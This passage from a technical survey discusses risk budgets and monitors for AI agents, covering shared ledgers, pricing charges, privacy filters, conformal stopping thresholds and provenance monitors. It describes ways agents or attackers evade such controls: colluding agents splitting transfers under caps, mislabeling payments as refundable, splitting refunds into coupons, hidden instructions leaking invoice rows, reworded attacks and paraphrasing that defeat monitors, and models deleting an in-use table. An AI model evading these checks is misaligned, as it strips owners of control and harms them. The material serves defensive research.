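A trusted pricing service sets the charge for each action from the tool's specification. The agent cannot influence the charge, because a confused or hijacked agent might describe a nonrefundable payment as refundable. Before the action, the program uses the path check from the previous section to reserve the charge in the ledgers of the agent, its workflow and the company.

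Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In a test on one machine, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds with a ledger held only in memory. A real ledger would also have to write to disk and coordinate between machines.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000 over a trading day of 1,000 ticks. In a normal tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, typically for about $15,000. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a reason to buy at once, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 ticks. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders during the rest of the day and 125 during the alert.

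With only the limits on each agent, the program approved every order, and the loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000.

With a shared budget of $250,000 in charges, the loss averaged about $120,000, or 48% of the tolerance, and never exceeded the tolerance in 300 runs. At a charge of 52 cents per dollar, the budget covers about $481,000 of orders, which lose an average of 25 cents per dollar. The margin is wide because each order is charged at a high quantile of its loss, and many independent orders rarely all go badly together.

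The protection can also hold up useful orders. The program approved all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it, and some of those it didn't approve may have been good purchases. Once the agents had used up the budget, ordinary orders also had to wait until it refilled.

Local limits did worse as the number of agents grew:

| Agents | Average loss with local limits, as a multiple of the tolerance |
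|---:|---:|
| 10 | Within the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

With the shared budget, the average loss stayed near 48% of the tolerance at every size. The 48-fold overrun occurs mostly because each agent adds about $12,000 of expected loss while the tolerance stays at $250,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss, so the result doesn't predict how far a real company would overrun its tolerance.

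The absence of overruns under the shared budget is also weaker evidence than it looks. The charges came from the same probability distribution that generated the losses, so they were accurate by construction. With accurate charges and a twofold margin, an overrun was very unlikely. The simulation confirms that the accounting works, but it can't show how accurately anyone could set charges for real actions.

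### Splitting, crowding out and pacing

In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the $50,000 cap. Every piece passed the local limits, and the total loss rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the agents split the transfer, because the charge depends on the amount transferred, not the number of payments.

At 52 cents per dollar, those payments used about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget and left almost nothing for honest agents. When each agent was limited to 5% of the budget, only $200,000 got through. Twenty colluding agents could still use up the whole budget, but not exceed it.

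A faulty workflow can likewise use up budget that other workflows need. When all workflows drew on a single ledger, a correctly functioning one completed 48% of its work while another malfunctioned. A nested ledger with a sub-budget of 60% of the total raised this to 89%, since the faulty workflow could no longer use the whole budget.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached $250,000. With instant information, the final loss was 3% above the tolerance. When the information arrived 50 ticks late, the loss reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker. The alert lasted only 50 ticks, so most orders had gone out before the breaker tripped. Checking the total before each order, as rule 15c3-5 requires of US brokers, avoids this delay.

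A patient attacker can exploit the budget refills instead. When the budget refilled in each of three windows, a campaign that spread its actions across them got 72% of them through. A single ledger for the whole period, with 1.5 times the tolerance, either blocked ordinary work or made no difference. In the main simulation, routine orders alone use about 85% of the budget in each window, so three windows of ordinary work need about 2.5 budgets.

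A long window is more practical for actions that routine work seldom requires. For example, the company could give payments to new suppliers a separate budget that refills only when a person approves it, while reorders from known suppliers continue under the daily budget.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the charges add up to no more than the budget. The real losses stay within the tolerance only if the charges are high enough, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested what happens when they aren't:

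| Fault | Runs in which the loss exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---:|
| Charges at half their true value | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers declared refundable | 77% |
| A shared cause reduces average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with charges corrected after 5 ticks | 39% |
| The same, with charges corrected after 10 ticks | No better than without correction |

**Charges that are too low.** At half the true charge, the budget covers about $962,000 of orders, with an average loss of about $240,000. That is just under the tolerance, so an unlucky run can easily exceed it. Nobody is warned, because the total in the ledger is still within the budget. Overcharging is much easier to notice. When charges were four times too high, the program approved only 5% of the proposed value, and people would soon complain about that. The pricing service should therefore overcharge when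 its estimate is uncertain.

A refundable payment is charged to the budget at a low rate because the company expects to get most of the money back. When payments were wrongly labeled refundable, the colluding agents moved $1.0 million instead of $459,000. To prevent this, the program should work out the type of action itself from the tool's signed specification and the request it sends, then check the result against the receipt. If it can't identify the type, it should charge the highest rate that might apply.

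Even honest people find it difficult to label tools by reversibility. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) drafted a registry that sorts 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. The registry disagreed with the developers' own labels on 118 of the 481 tools for which they could be compared. Sufi also rated 148 tools, matching the registry on only 75 and choosing a stricter class for 67. These ratings don't establish which labels were right, because Sufi coauthored the registry and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested.

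An undo command may not restore everything that matters. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Similarly, people who have read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted. A pricing service that treats an action as fully reversible because a "refund" or "delete" function exists will set the charge too low.

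A shared cause can also worsen recovery. Suppose the price alert was false and all fifty agents bought the same part. When they try to return it, the supplier may refuse, and reselling so much at once would push the price down. If the company recovers only 25% on average, it loses 75 cents per dollar on orders that the ledger charged at 52 cents. Averaging over many orders no longer provides a margin, because the orders all turn out badly together.

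The program can raise its charges once it detects the shared cause, but it has very little time to do so. During the alert, the agents propose about $40,000 of orders per tick, and the program charges about $21,000 for them. At that rate, a full budget lasts about twelve ticks and a half-used one about six. If the correction comes ten ticks late, the agents may already have spent nearly everything.

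The program could instead raise the charge for each further order as soon as several agents propose the same kind of purchase, before anyone knows why. This would also block some sensible orders. How steeply to raise the charge is an open problem, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider pricing of this kind the main obstacle to a usable system.

The exact percentages in the table depend on invented numbers, such as the length of the alert and the size of the orders. An owner can still learn more from the failures than from the successes, because a real pricing service is likely to make all of these mistakes at some point.

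### Why a quantile is a questionable measure of risk

A 95% quantile does not measure how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that the quantile is the smallest loss in those cases, although people often describe it as the largest.

Suppose that deleting an old database has a 3% chance of costing the company $100,000 and otherwise costs nothing. The 95% quantile of the loss is zero, so the ledger would charge nothing for each deletion and let an agent delete any number of such databases. Yet twenty independent deletions have a 46% chance of causing at least one loss and an expected cost of $60,000.

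Adding quantiles can underestimate the total, even for just two of these deletions. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 5.9%, so the 95% quantile of the combined loss is $100,000, while the two separate charges add up to zero. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the same example with bonds. This flaw is the argument for the Basel Committee's decision to replace a 99% quantile, known as *value at risk*, with *expected shortfall* at 97.5% in international bank rules.

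Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. For the database, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% in which the company loses $100,000 and another 2% in which it loses nothing, so the average is $60,000. An agent with a $250,000 budget could then make four such deletions instead of an unlimited number.

Acerbi and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the individual expected shortfalls, however closely the losses depend on each other. Adding up such charges is therefore safe if each one is correct. It would not have prevented the shared-cause failure, because the estimates for single orders were wrong by then. Under the simulation's normal conditions, expected shortfall is about 60 cents per dollar, more than 52 but well below 75.

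Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that value at risk may be the wrong measure. They chose it because operators know it and simulating it takes little compute, but the same ledger could use expected shortfall instead. Expected shortfall seems clearly better for irreversible actions with rare but large losses. However, it requires an estimate of how large those losses are, and a company that has never lost a database has little data on how much it would lose.

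### Do real agents act together?

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents do the same thing. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, they compared repeated attempts at 165 tasks. The agent's choice of external action, such as a refund or an update, depended far more on the task than on the individual attempt.

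AgentDojo tests whether agents follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. The researchers examined 35 hidden instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs, in which agents were working on different tasks for their users. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same kind of external action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

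Probably fewer than 84% of the agents obeyed. For another test, Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of one Claude model on the same benchmark, and the attack reached its goal in only 47 of those 949 runs. The categories behind the 84% are broad, such as "send" or "delete", so some agents may have matched them by doing their own tasks.

The traces support the assumption that agents in the same situation tend to act alike, as expected when they use similar models. They don't include data on losses or refunds, so they can't show how often a shared cause also makes recovery worse.

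### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) borrows more directly from insurance. It describes a gate that compares each action with a safer alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The gate estimates how much more the company could lose from the real action and reserves that amount from a budget. If the remaining budget is too small, the gate carries out the safer alternative or refers the decision to a person. A contract fixes the alternatives in advance, so nobody can choose one that makes the reserve for a risky action too small.

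In one of Chen's tests, the gate allowed payments to a customer of up to $50 without any reserve, so an agent could avoid the reserve by splitting a $500 refund into ten $50 coupons. Chen's fix is to calculate the reserve from the running total *E* of payments to that customer, as 1.5 × (*E* − 50) once *E* is above 50. The first coupon then adds nothing to the reserve and the other nine add 75 each, for a total of 675, the same as for a single $500 refund.

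In a companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen proves that splitting payments into more steps doesn't change their total cost under any rule that depends only on the running total. Let Φ(*E*) be the reserve for a total of *E*. Payments that raise the total from *E*₀ to *E*₁ and then to *E*₂ cost Φ(*E*₁) − Φ(*E*₀) and Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₁). The middle terms cancel when these are added, leaving Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₀). The proof covers only payments that count towards the same total. If an agent spreads payments over several customer accounts, each account's total starts from zero unless the company links the accounts.

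Even with equal prices, an agent can still issue some of the coupons. With a budget of 500, the free coupon and six others would go through, giving away $350 before the gate blocked the eighth. Chen's gate therefore prices the whole bundle before allowing any of it, which works only if the gate can detect that the coupons belong together.

Chen also tested the gate with three models on two database jobs in which the obvious action was harmful. With a budget of 500 units, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which was guaranteed because the harmful actions needed reserves of several thousand units. With 6,500 units, enough to delete a table that was still in use, two of the models deleted it in all five of their runs and the third deleted it in two.

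Chen's ledger can serve several agents at once, although Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe Chen's gate as covering a single agent's run. The irreversibility budget is therefore closer to Chen's design than their description suggests. Its main addition is that the same charge counts against the agent, the workflow and the company together.

### Insuring what the budget lets through

Insurance can compensate an owner for losses within the budget. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets the premium for a run at (1 + θ) times its expected loss plus λ times its expected shortfall, where θ and λ are the insurer's surcharges. With an expected loss of $100, an expected shortfall of $2,000, θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the premium is $320.

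Xu and colleagues found that accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays. In a test on 1,000 recorded coding runs, intervening before risky actions, for example with a review, reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of runs by 72%. The researchers valued losses using their own rules, not insurance claims, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the figures. They limit their approach to agents with a narrow role and fixed permissions, because an insurer has no comparable history for an agent that may do anything.

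*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines insurance with collateral for each job. The company that provides the agent puts up the collateral, and an underwriter covers the rest of the client's possible loss for a premium. On a $10,000 transfer with a 2% chance of total loss and $4,000 of collateral, the underwriter's expected loss is $120, and the premium is that amount plus a surcharge. The collateral gives the provider a reason to be careful. But the paper's simulation treats jobs as independent, so it leaves out events like the price alert.

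Shared causes are a problem for insurers too. Suppose a faulty model update has a 1% chance of occurring in a year and would raise the average loss per customer from $10 to $1,010. Adding customers averages out their separate accidents, but by Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $100.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has warned that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not a thousand or more correlated claims (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*). Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, and critics have pointed to this commercial interest (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent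 risks multiply*). The concern about correlated claims doesn't depend on that interest, since insurers that are excluding AI from their policies have the opposite one.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at a model provider. An owner whose agents all use the same model may therefore be uninsured when they fail together, and would have to keep that loss small enough to bear alone.

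## Budgeting the probability of harm over a whole run

Premiums and charges in dollars work for losses that someone can price. For other harms, such as publishing patients' medical records, an owner may want to cap the chance that they happen at all during a run. The owner could, for example, allow a total risk of 1% and have each risky action use up part of it. The privacy budgets mentioned earlier work similarly, and statisticians have studied what happens when the person using one chooses each step after seeing the last result.

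### How small leaks add up

Suppose a hospital answers questions about its patients, such as how many have diabetes. Anyone who asks just before and just after a new patient arrives can work out whether that patient has diabetes. *Differential privacy*, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, guards against this by adding random noise to every answer. The protection depends on a number ε. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any answer by at most *e*^ε, so with ε = 0.1 the probability can rise by at most about 10%.

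Under *basic composition*, the leaks from separate answers add up. A hundred answers with ε = 0.1 have a total of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and protects almost nobody. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a tighter limit in 2010, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). Under this *advanced composition*, the total for *k* answers is

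*k*ε(*e*^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/η)),

where η is a small probability that the limit fails. With η at one in a million, the hundred answers have a total of 1.05 + 5.26, or about 6.3.

The total is lower because the leaks partly cancel. Some noisy answers make a certain patient seem more likely to be in the data, and others less likely. The formula helps only with long sequences. For ten answers it gives 1.8, while basic composition gives 1.

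Risks of harm don't cancel in this way, since a harmless email can't make up for one that leaked a customer list. Adding the risks is also nearly exact when they are small and independent. For a hundred actions with a 0.01% risk each, addition gives 1%, while the exact probability of at least one harm is 0.995%.

### Filters for questions chosen along the way

Both limits assume that someone fixes the number of answers, and the ε of each, before the first question. An analyst might instead keep asking until an answer looks interesting, just as an agent picks each action after reading the last result. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016), Rogers, Roth and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A *privacy filter* has a fixed budget and blocks any question that could take the total leak over it. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and reports a running upper limit on the total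 leak.

Adding up the values of ε works for both the odometer and the filter, even if the analyst chose those values along the way. Putting them into the advanced formula can give a limit that is too low. The leak rises and falls as answers arrive, so a limit that almost certainly holds after exactly 100 answers may fail earlier, and an analyst who notices this can stop there. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer sometimes has to report a larger total than the advanced formula gives. A filter can avoid this increase because it guarantees only one total, which the owner sets in advance.

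Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, found a filter that adds almost nothing to the calculated leak. Before each question, the program adds up the squares of all the ε values, including the new one, to get *V*. It allows the question only if √(2*V* ln(1/η)) + *V*/2 is within the budget. For the hundred answers above, *V* is 1 and the total leak is about 5.8. With a budget of 1 and ε = 0.01 for each answer, the filter allows 349 answers, while plain addition allows 100.

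Instead of a single ε, a program can record the full probability distribution of each answer's leak. This gives exact totals if the analyst fixes the sequence of questions in advance, but *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter based on these distributions can let an adaptive analyst exceed the budget. Such a filter is safe for every budget only if all the possible totals can be ranked from least to most revealing, which almost never holds for realistic questions. The paper also proves that the excess is limited for a widely used version. An owner who wants a risk budget for an agent therefore has good reason to use plain addition, which stays valid however the agent adapts.

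### Charging for authority instead of exploration

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies plain addition to trees of agents in a method called *Progressive Risk Vesting*. Sub-agents start in a *sandbox*, an environment whose outside controls prevent them from causing the harm in question. For example, if the harm were a broken shop, a copy of the company's code with no network connection would count as a sandbox. Work in the sandbox costs money and takes computing time but uses none of the risk budget. The program deducts from the risk budget only when it approves an action that could cause the harm or grants a permission that could lead to such an action.

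Suppose the risk budget is 5% and each sub-agent with real authority has a 1% chance of causing harm. If the program counts every sub-agent against the budget at launch, the main agent can have only five. If it counts only the one whose work goes live, the main agent can try many more and pick the best. In Wang's simulation of this choice, the best number of sub-agents to try rose from 5 to 14, and the result was 5.75% better after subtracting a penalty for each attempt. The simulation used random numbers in place of real agents, so the gain for an actual coding agent could be quite different.

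Each retry of a failed action needs a new charge, because it could also cause harm. A lasting permission, such as a password for the live database, needs a charge that covers everything the agent could do with it. An agent can pass part of its risk budget to sub-agents under the same conservation rule as money.

Let *H*ᵢ be the event that the *i*th approved action causes the harm, and let *a*ᵢ be the allowance the program charges for it. Wang's theorem has two conditions:

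- Given everything the program knows when it approves the action, the probability of *H*ᵢ is at most *a*ᵢ.
- In every possible run, the allowances add up to at most δ.

The chance of any harm in the run is then at most δ.

The proof starts from the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so P(any harm) ≤ P(*H*₁) + P(*H*₂) + … . Each P(*H*ᵢ) is the chance of *H*ᵢ given the history, averaged over all the ways the run could have gone. By the first condition, this is at most the average of *a*ᵢ. The sum is therefore at most the average of *a*₁ + *a*₂ + …, which the second condition keeps at or below δ.

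The proof does not assume the actions are independent. If one misunderstanding makes ten actions go wrong together, the sum counts the same bad run ten times, which only makes the limit stricter than necessary. The proof also holds when the agent uses earlier results to decide what to do next and when to stop.

### When selection doubles the risk

Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "given everything the program knows". Suppose half of all sub-agents' requests are harmless and the other half each have a 0.2% chance of causing harm. A monitor that can't tell them apart reports 0.1% for each request, which is correct on average. But the parent agent has seen the sub-agents' work and requests real authority only for the difficult cases, which in this example are the risky half. Each approved action then has a 0.2% risk but counts as only 0.1% against the budget. With a 2% budget, the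 program approves twenty such actions, and if their risks are independent, the real chance of harm is 3.9%.

The selection in this example can happen without anyone being dishonest, because difficult jobs often need real access. A tree of agents can repeat the same selection at every level. The remedy is to estimate the risk among requests that reached approval in the same way, rather than among all requests. Wang suggests starting with separate estimates for fixed groups of requests, but leaves open how to obtain reliable allowances.

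To show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.1%, an owner needs about 3,000 independent trials under the same conditions, all without harm. That may be possible for a routine database update, which a company can rehearse on copies, but it is hardly possible for an action the agent has just invented. The program should refuse such a new action, keep it in the sandbox or ask a person.

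### How authority spreads

Wang also calculates what happens without a cap on the total. Each agent with real authority has a chance *p* of causing harm and passes authority to a random number of successors, with an average of *r*. If agents act independently and the tree can grow forever, the chance of no harm, *h*, is the largest solution of

*h* = (1 − *p*)ψ(*h*).

The factor 1 − *p* is the chance that the first agent causes no harm. The function ψ(*h*) is the chance that none of its successors' trees causes any. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then ψ(*h*) = *e*^(*r*(*h* − 1)). The solutions are:

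| Average successors with authority | Chance of any harm if *p* = 0.1% | Chance of any harm if *p* = 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.4 | 51.3% | 51.1% |

If each agent has half a successor on average, the tree contains two agents on average, and the total risk is about 2*p*. In general, when the average number of successors *r* is below 1, the total risk is about *p*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is exactly 1, most trees die out quickly, but a few become very large. The total risk is then roughly √(2*p*), or about 4.5% for *p* = 0.1%, and making each agent ten times safer reduces it only about threefold.

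If each agent has more than one successor on average, some trees never stop growing, and a tree that never stops will eventually cause harm however small *p* is. With an average of 1.4 successors, 51.1% of trees never stop, so making the agents safer can't bring the risk below 51.1%.

Real runs end, which removes the floor, and real agents' mistakes are rarely independent. The calculation is still a useful warning to watch the average number of successors with authority. An agent that starts ten sandboxed helpers and grants authority to one in twenty averages 0.5 such successors, while an agent that starts two and authorises both averages 2. A cap on the sum of the allowances protects the owner in either case, provided the allowances are correct.

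### Setting a stopping point from past runs

Estimating the risk of each action is hard, so an owner might prefer to measure how often whole runs end badly. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called *CARB* (Conformal Agent Risk Budget). In their *G-CARB* method, a program scores the risk of every proposed action from 0 to 1 and stops the run before the first action that scores above a threshold λ.

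To choose λ, the owner replays *n* recorded runs and counts those in which harm would have occurred before the program stopped them. Call this number *S*(λ). If the owner accepts harm in a fraction α of runs, the program uses the highest λ for which

(1 + *S*(λ))/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next run is harmful. With 492 recorded runs and α = 5%, the threshold can let harm through in at most 23 of them. No threshold can meet a budget below about 0.2% with that many runs, and a budget of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 runs.

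The owner has to count harm per run, because dividing harm by the number of steps can hide it. If every run has 100 steps and one run in five contains a single harmful step, only 0.2% of steps are harmful, but 20% of runs are. Adding harmless steps to each run lowers the per-step rate without changing the per-run rate.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded runs for each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The runs came from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions described earlier. The researchers repeatedly used half the runs to set the threshold and the other half to test it. With a budget of 5%, the results were:

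| What the threshold limits | Runs with harm, Qwen2.5 | Runs with harm, Qwen3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| Harm per step | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Harm per run | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The limit on harm per step seemed to work, with rates of 2.7% and 3.4%, but it prevented no harm for Qwen2.5. The comparison is imperfect because the program that applied this limit also saw only the current action.

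The protection also blocked a lot of useful work. The Qwen2.5 agent completed 44% of its tasks without a threshold, but 17% under a version of the per-run limit that prevented about the same amount of harm as the main one. With Qwen3, that version stopped 99% of runs. A better scoring method would probably stop fewer harmless runs, since this one only added up fixed weights for features such as "sends something outside".

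The guarantee limits only the average rate of harm across runs. An owner who accepts a 5% probability of harm per run should expect up to 50 harmful runs in every 1,000 on average, and a given batch of 1,000 may contain more. Harm could also be common in one kind of task and absent from the rest.

### When agents or attackers adapt

The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs and the next run are *exchangeable*, meaning equally likely to have occurred in any order. The next run is then no more likely than any recorded run to be unusually bad. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also notes for a similar method. The agent may therefore adapt within a run, but the distribution of runs must not change between the recorded runs and the next one.

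Attackers can break this assumption. Suppose 20% of the recorded runs contained an attack and the program stopped three quarters of those attacks, so harm occurred in 5% of runs. If attackers then find wording that gets past the program half the time and attack 60% of new runs, harm occurs in 30% of those runs. No number of old recordings would be enough to detect this increase.

Ordinary changes, such as installing a new model or assigning harder jobs, can break it too. The agent may also behave differently if the program's feedback includes why an action was too risky, because the agent can then look for another way to do the same thing. Yu and colleagues' replay is valid only if the program gives the agent no feedback before ending the run. A program that gives warnings or allows retries needs new recordings made under those conditions.

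The owner can set a new threshold after every change and have people check a random sample of recent runs for harm. A rise in harm would be a reason to pause the agents while someone investigates. But new recordings help only against attacks that have already happened, so the owner also needs restrictions that don't depend on a score, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients. Wang's method doesn't require exchangeable runs, but an attacker can still make its allowances wrong.

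### Harm from a combination of actions

Reading a private file and emailing an outside accountant may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file. Fixed charges for each action can't represent this. Suppose an owner wants to allow two private reads, or two outside messages, but not a read followed by a message. Let *a* be the charge for a read, *b* the charge for a message and *B* the budget. Allowing either of these pairs requires 2*a* ≤ *B* and 2*b* ≤ *B*. Adding these and dividing by two gives *a* + *b* ≤ *B*, so the budget also allows a read followed by a message. The total is also the same in either order, although a message sent before the read can't contain what the agent learned from it.

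The charge for a message therefore has to depend on what the agent has already done. Wang's first condition requires this, because the allowance must be valid given the whole history. A simple rule is to charge heavily for any message sent outside after the agent has read private data, but this would also block many innocent messages. A program can be more selective if it tracks where the data in each message came from.

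*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The researchers' monitor records which sources the agent used for each file. If the agent makes a new file from several sources, the monitor assumes that the file may contain data from all of them, then compares those sources with the user's instructions.

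In tests with two small models, the monitor reduced the number of attacked runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. With each model, the agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless jobs. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps. It caught 60 when the attacks were adapted to it, and 51 when the record of the agent's actions had gaps.

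Yu and colleagues' main version, G-CARB, uses similar links between actions to score risk. They tested it on 80 artificial leaks and 240 harmless sequences that resembled them. A program that scored only the current action stopped every leak but also two thirds of the harmless sequences. With the full history, it stopped one third of the harmless sequences, because unrelated private files raised the score. G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless sequences. But when the researchers removed the records linking the actions and reworded the leaked text, every leak got through. An agent could unintentionally cause the same failure by paraphrasing a private file, so a program that can't trace a message's sources should hold the message for review.

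Asking a person to approve the message helps only if that person can see what led to it. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from agents. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw a full log of earlier steps and 24.2% for those who saw a short statement of what the file contained and where it came from. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance.

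### A remaining budget in the agent's state

All of these methods put a program around a finished agent. Developers can also train an agent to stay within a budget using *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions give good results. The standard way to add a safety limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which every action has a safety cost as well as a task cost. The agent learns to do the task well while keeping its expected total safety cost below a budget *d*.

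A limit on the expected cost still allows the cost to vary widely between runs. If the limit *d* is 10, an agent can meet it by using 0 in half its runs and 20 in the other half. The agent also normally chooses its actions without knowing how much of the budget it has used, so it can't become more careful as the budget runs low.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the agent's *state*, the information on which it bases each choice. The remaining budget *z* starts at the full budget *d*, and after an action with safety cost *l* it becomes (*z* − *l*)/γ. The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 200 counts for 13% as much as one at the start. Harm late in a run is as bad as harm early on, so an owner should set γ to 1, which makes *z* equal to *d* minus the safety costs so far. If *z* falls below zero,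 the training program replaces the normal task cost with an infinite penalty.

The best possible agent under these rules does not exceed the budget in any run, if it always has a safe option such as stopping. The same agent can work with different budgets, because a new budget is a different starting value of *z*. In practice, training has to use a large finite penalty. Sootla and colleagues proved that the best achievable result approaches the ideal one as the penalty grows, but a trained agent can still exceed the budget. An owner should therefore also keep a hard cap outside the agent.

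Keeping the total of the safety costs within *d* in every run keeps the chance of harm below *d* if those costs are allowances that meet Wang's first condition. If they are only rough scores, the total may have little to do with harm, even when the agent keeps it within *d*.

Later work has extended the idea. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes ways to adjust the budget so that the agent breaks the limit less often during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites work by McMahan and Zhu on limits that must hold at every step, including proofs that some problems with such limits are hard to solve. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) describes a method that tracks the remaining safety budget while a language model writes its answer, without retraining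 the model.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a remaining budget to agents that use tools. Before each action, the system samples several possible outcomes, scores the harm of each and calculates a weighted average of the worst ones, much like expected shortfall. The action goes ahead only if this average fits within the remaining budget. With one model, Llama3-70B, the success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent read fell from 45.5% to about 14%. The success rate of attacks in the user's own prompt fell from 88% to 43.5%, which is still very high.

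The system subtracts the harm that actually occurs, not the risk it accepted, so an agent can keep repeating a risky action without using up its budget until harm occurs. Suppose the budget is 10 and each action has a 1% chance of causing 8 units of harm and otherwise causes none. The average harm over the worst 5% of outcomes is 1.6, which is within the budget, so the system allows the action. If no harm occurs, the budget is still 10 and the agent can take the same action again. After one harmful outcome, the remaining 2 is enough to allow another action, and a second harmful outcome brings the total to 16. Subtracting 1.6 every time, whatever the outcome, would limit the agent to six such actions.

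## Choosing the size of a budget and what happens when it runs out

An owner can set a budget based on the largest acceptable loss or on what ordinary runs cost. The two methods usually give compatible budgets for short, routine jobs but often don't for long ones, because an agent that is succeeding can spend as much as one that is stuck.

### From the tolerable loss down

Suppose the company can accept wasting $120 on agents in one night, and up to six runs may be active when the staff go home. Each run can then have a budget of $20. The company should divide by six even if runs rarely get stuck, because all six may use the same model and hit the same fault. If the program checks spending only after each call, the company should also subtract the possible overshoot, which is up to $1.50 for a run with three agents, leaving $18.50 per run.

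The same method works for effects. If it costs $20 of staff time to restore a wrongly deleted record and the company can accept a loss of $1,000, it can allow fifty deletions. This limit doesn't depend on how many deletions the job needs. If the job needs more, someone can review the extra deletions or find a cheaper way to undo them.

### From normal use up

The other method is to record how much of the budgeted resource a sample of runs used without a cap, then set the budget near the top of that range. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends starting at the 99th percentile. A small sample makes this estimate unreliable. With 100 recorded runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that every run used less than the true 99th percentile. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs.

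The same task can also use up to thirty times as many tokens in one run as in another, according to a study cited by Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They first set their own caps from percentiles, but for seven of eleven practice tasks the medium cap was too small to cover the first model call. They switched to multiples of the cost of one attempt. The cost of one attempt is a useful minimum for any budget.

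In their experiment, a small open model tried to repair 136 short programs, four times each. It succeeded in 73.5% of runs without a cap and 53.5% with a cap that allowed about two attempts. The cap reduced the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

A looser cap might have kept most of that saving. About a quarter of the uncapped runs reached a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and by simple arithmetic those runs used almost all the tokens. A cap of 10,000 tokens would have saved roughly three quarters of the total and affected only the runs that needed more.

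### When successful runs cost as much as stuck ones

A cap works well in that experiment because the failures were far more expensive than the successes. Suppose instead that the company looks back at 100 overnight runs of its coding agent and finds this:

| Kind of run | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small job, finished | 85 | $5 |
| Large job, finished | 10 | $90 |
| Stuck until morning | 5 | $96 |

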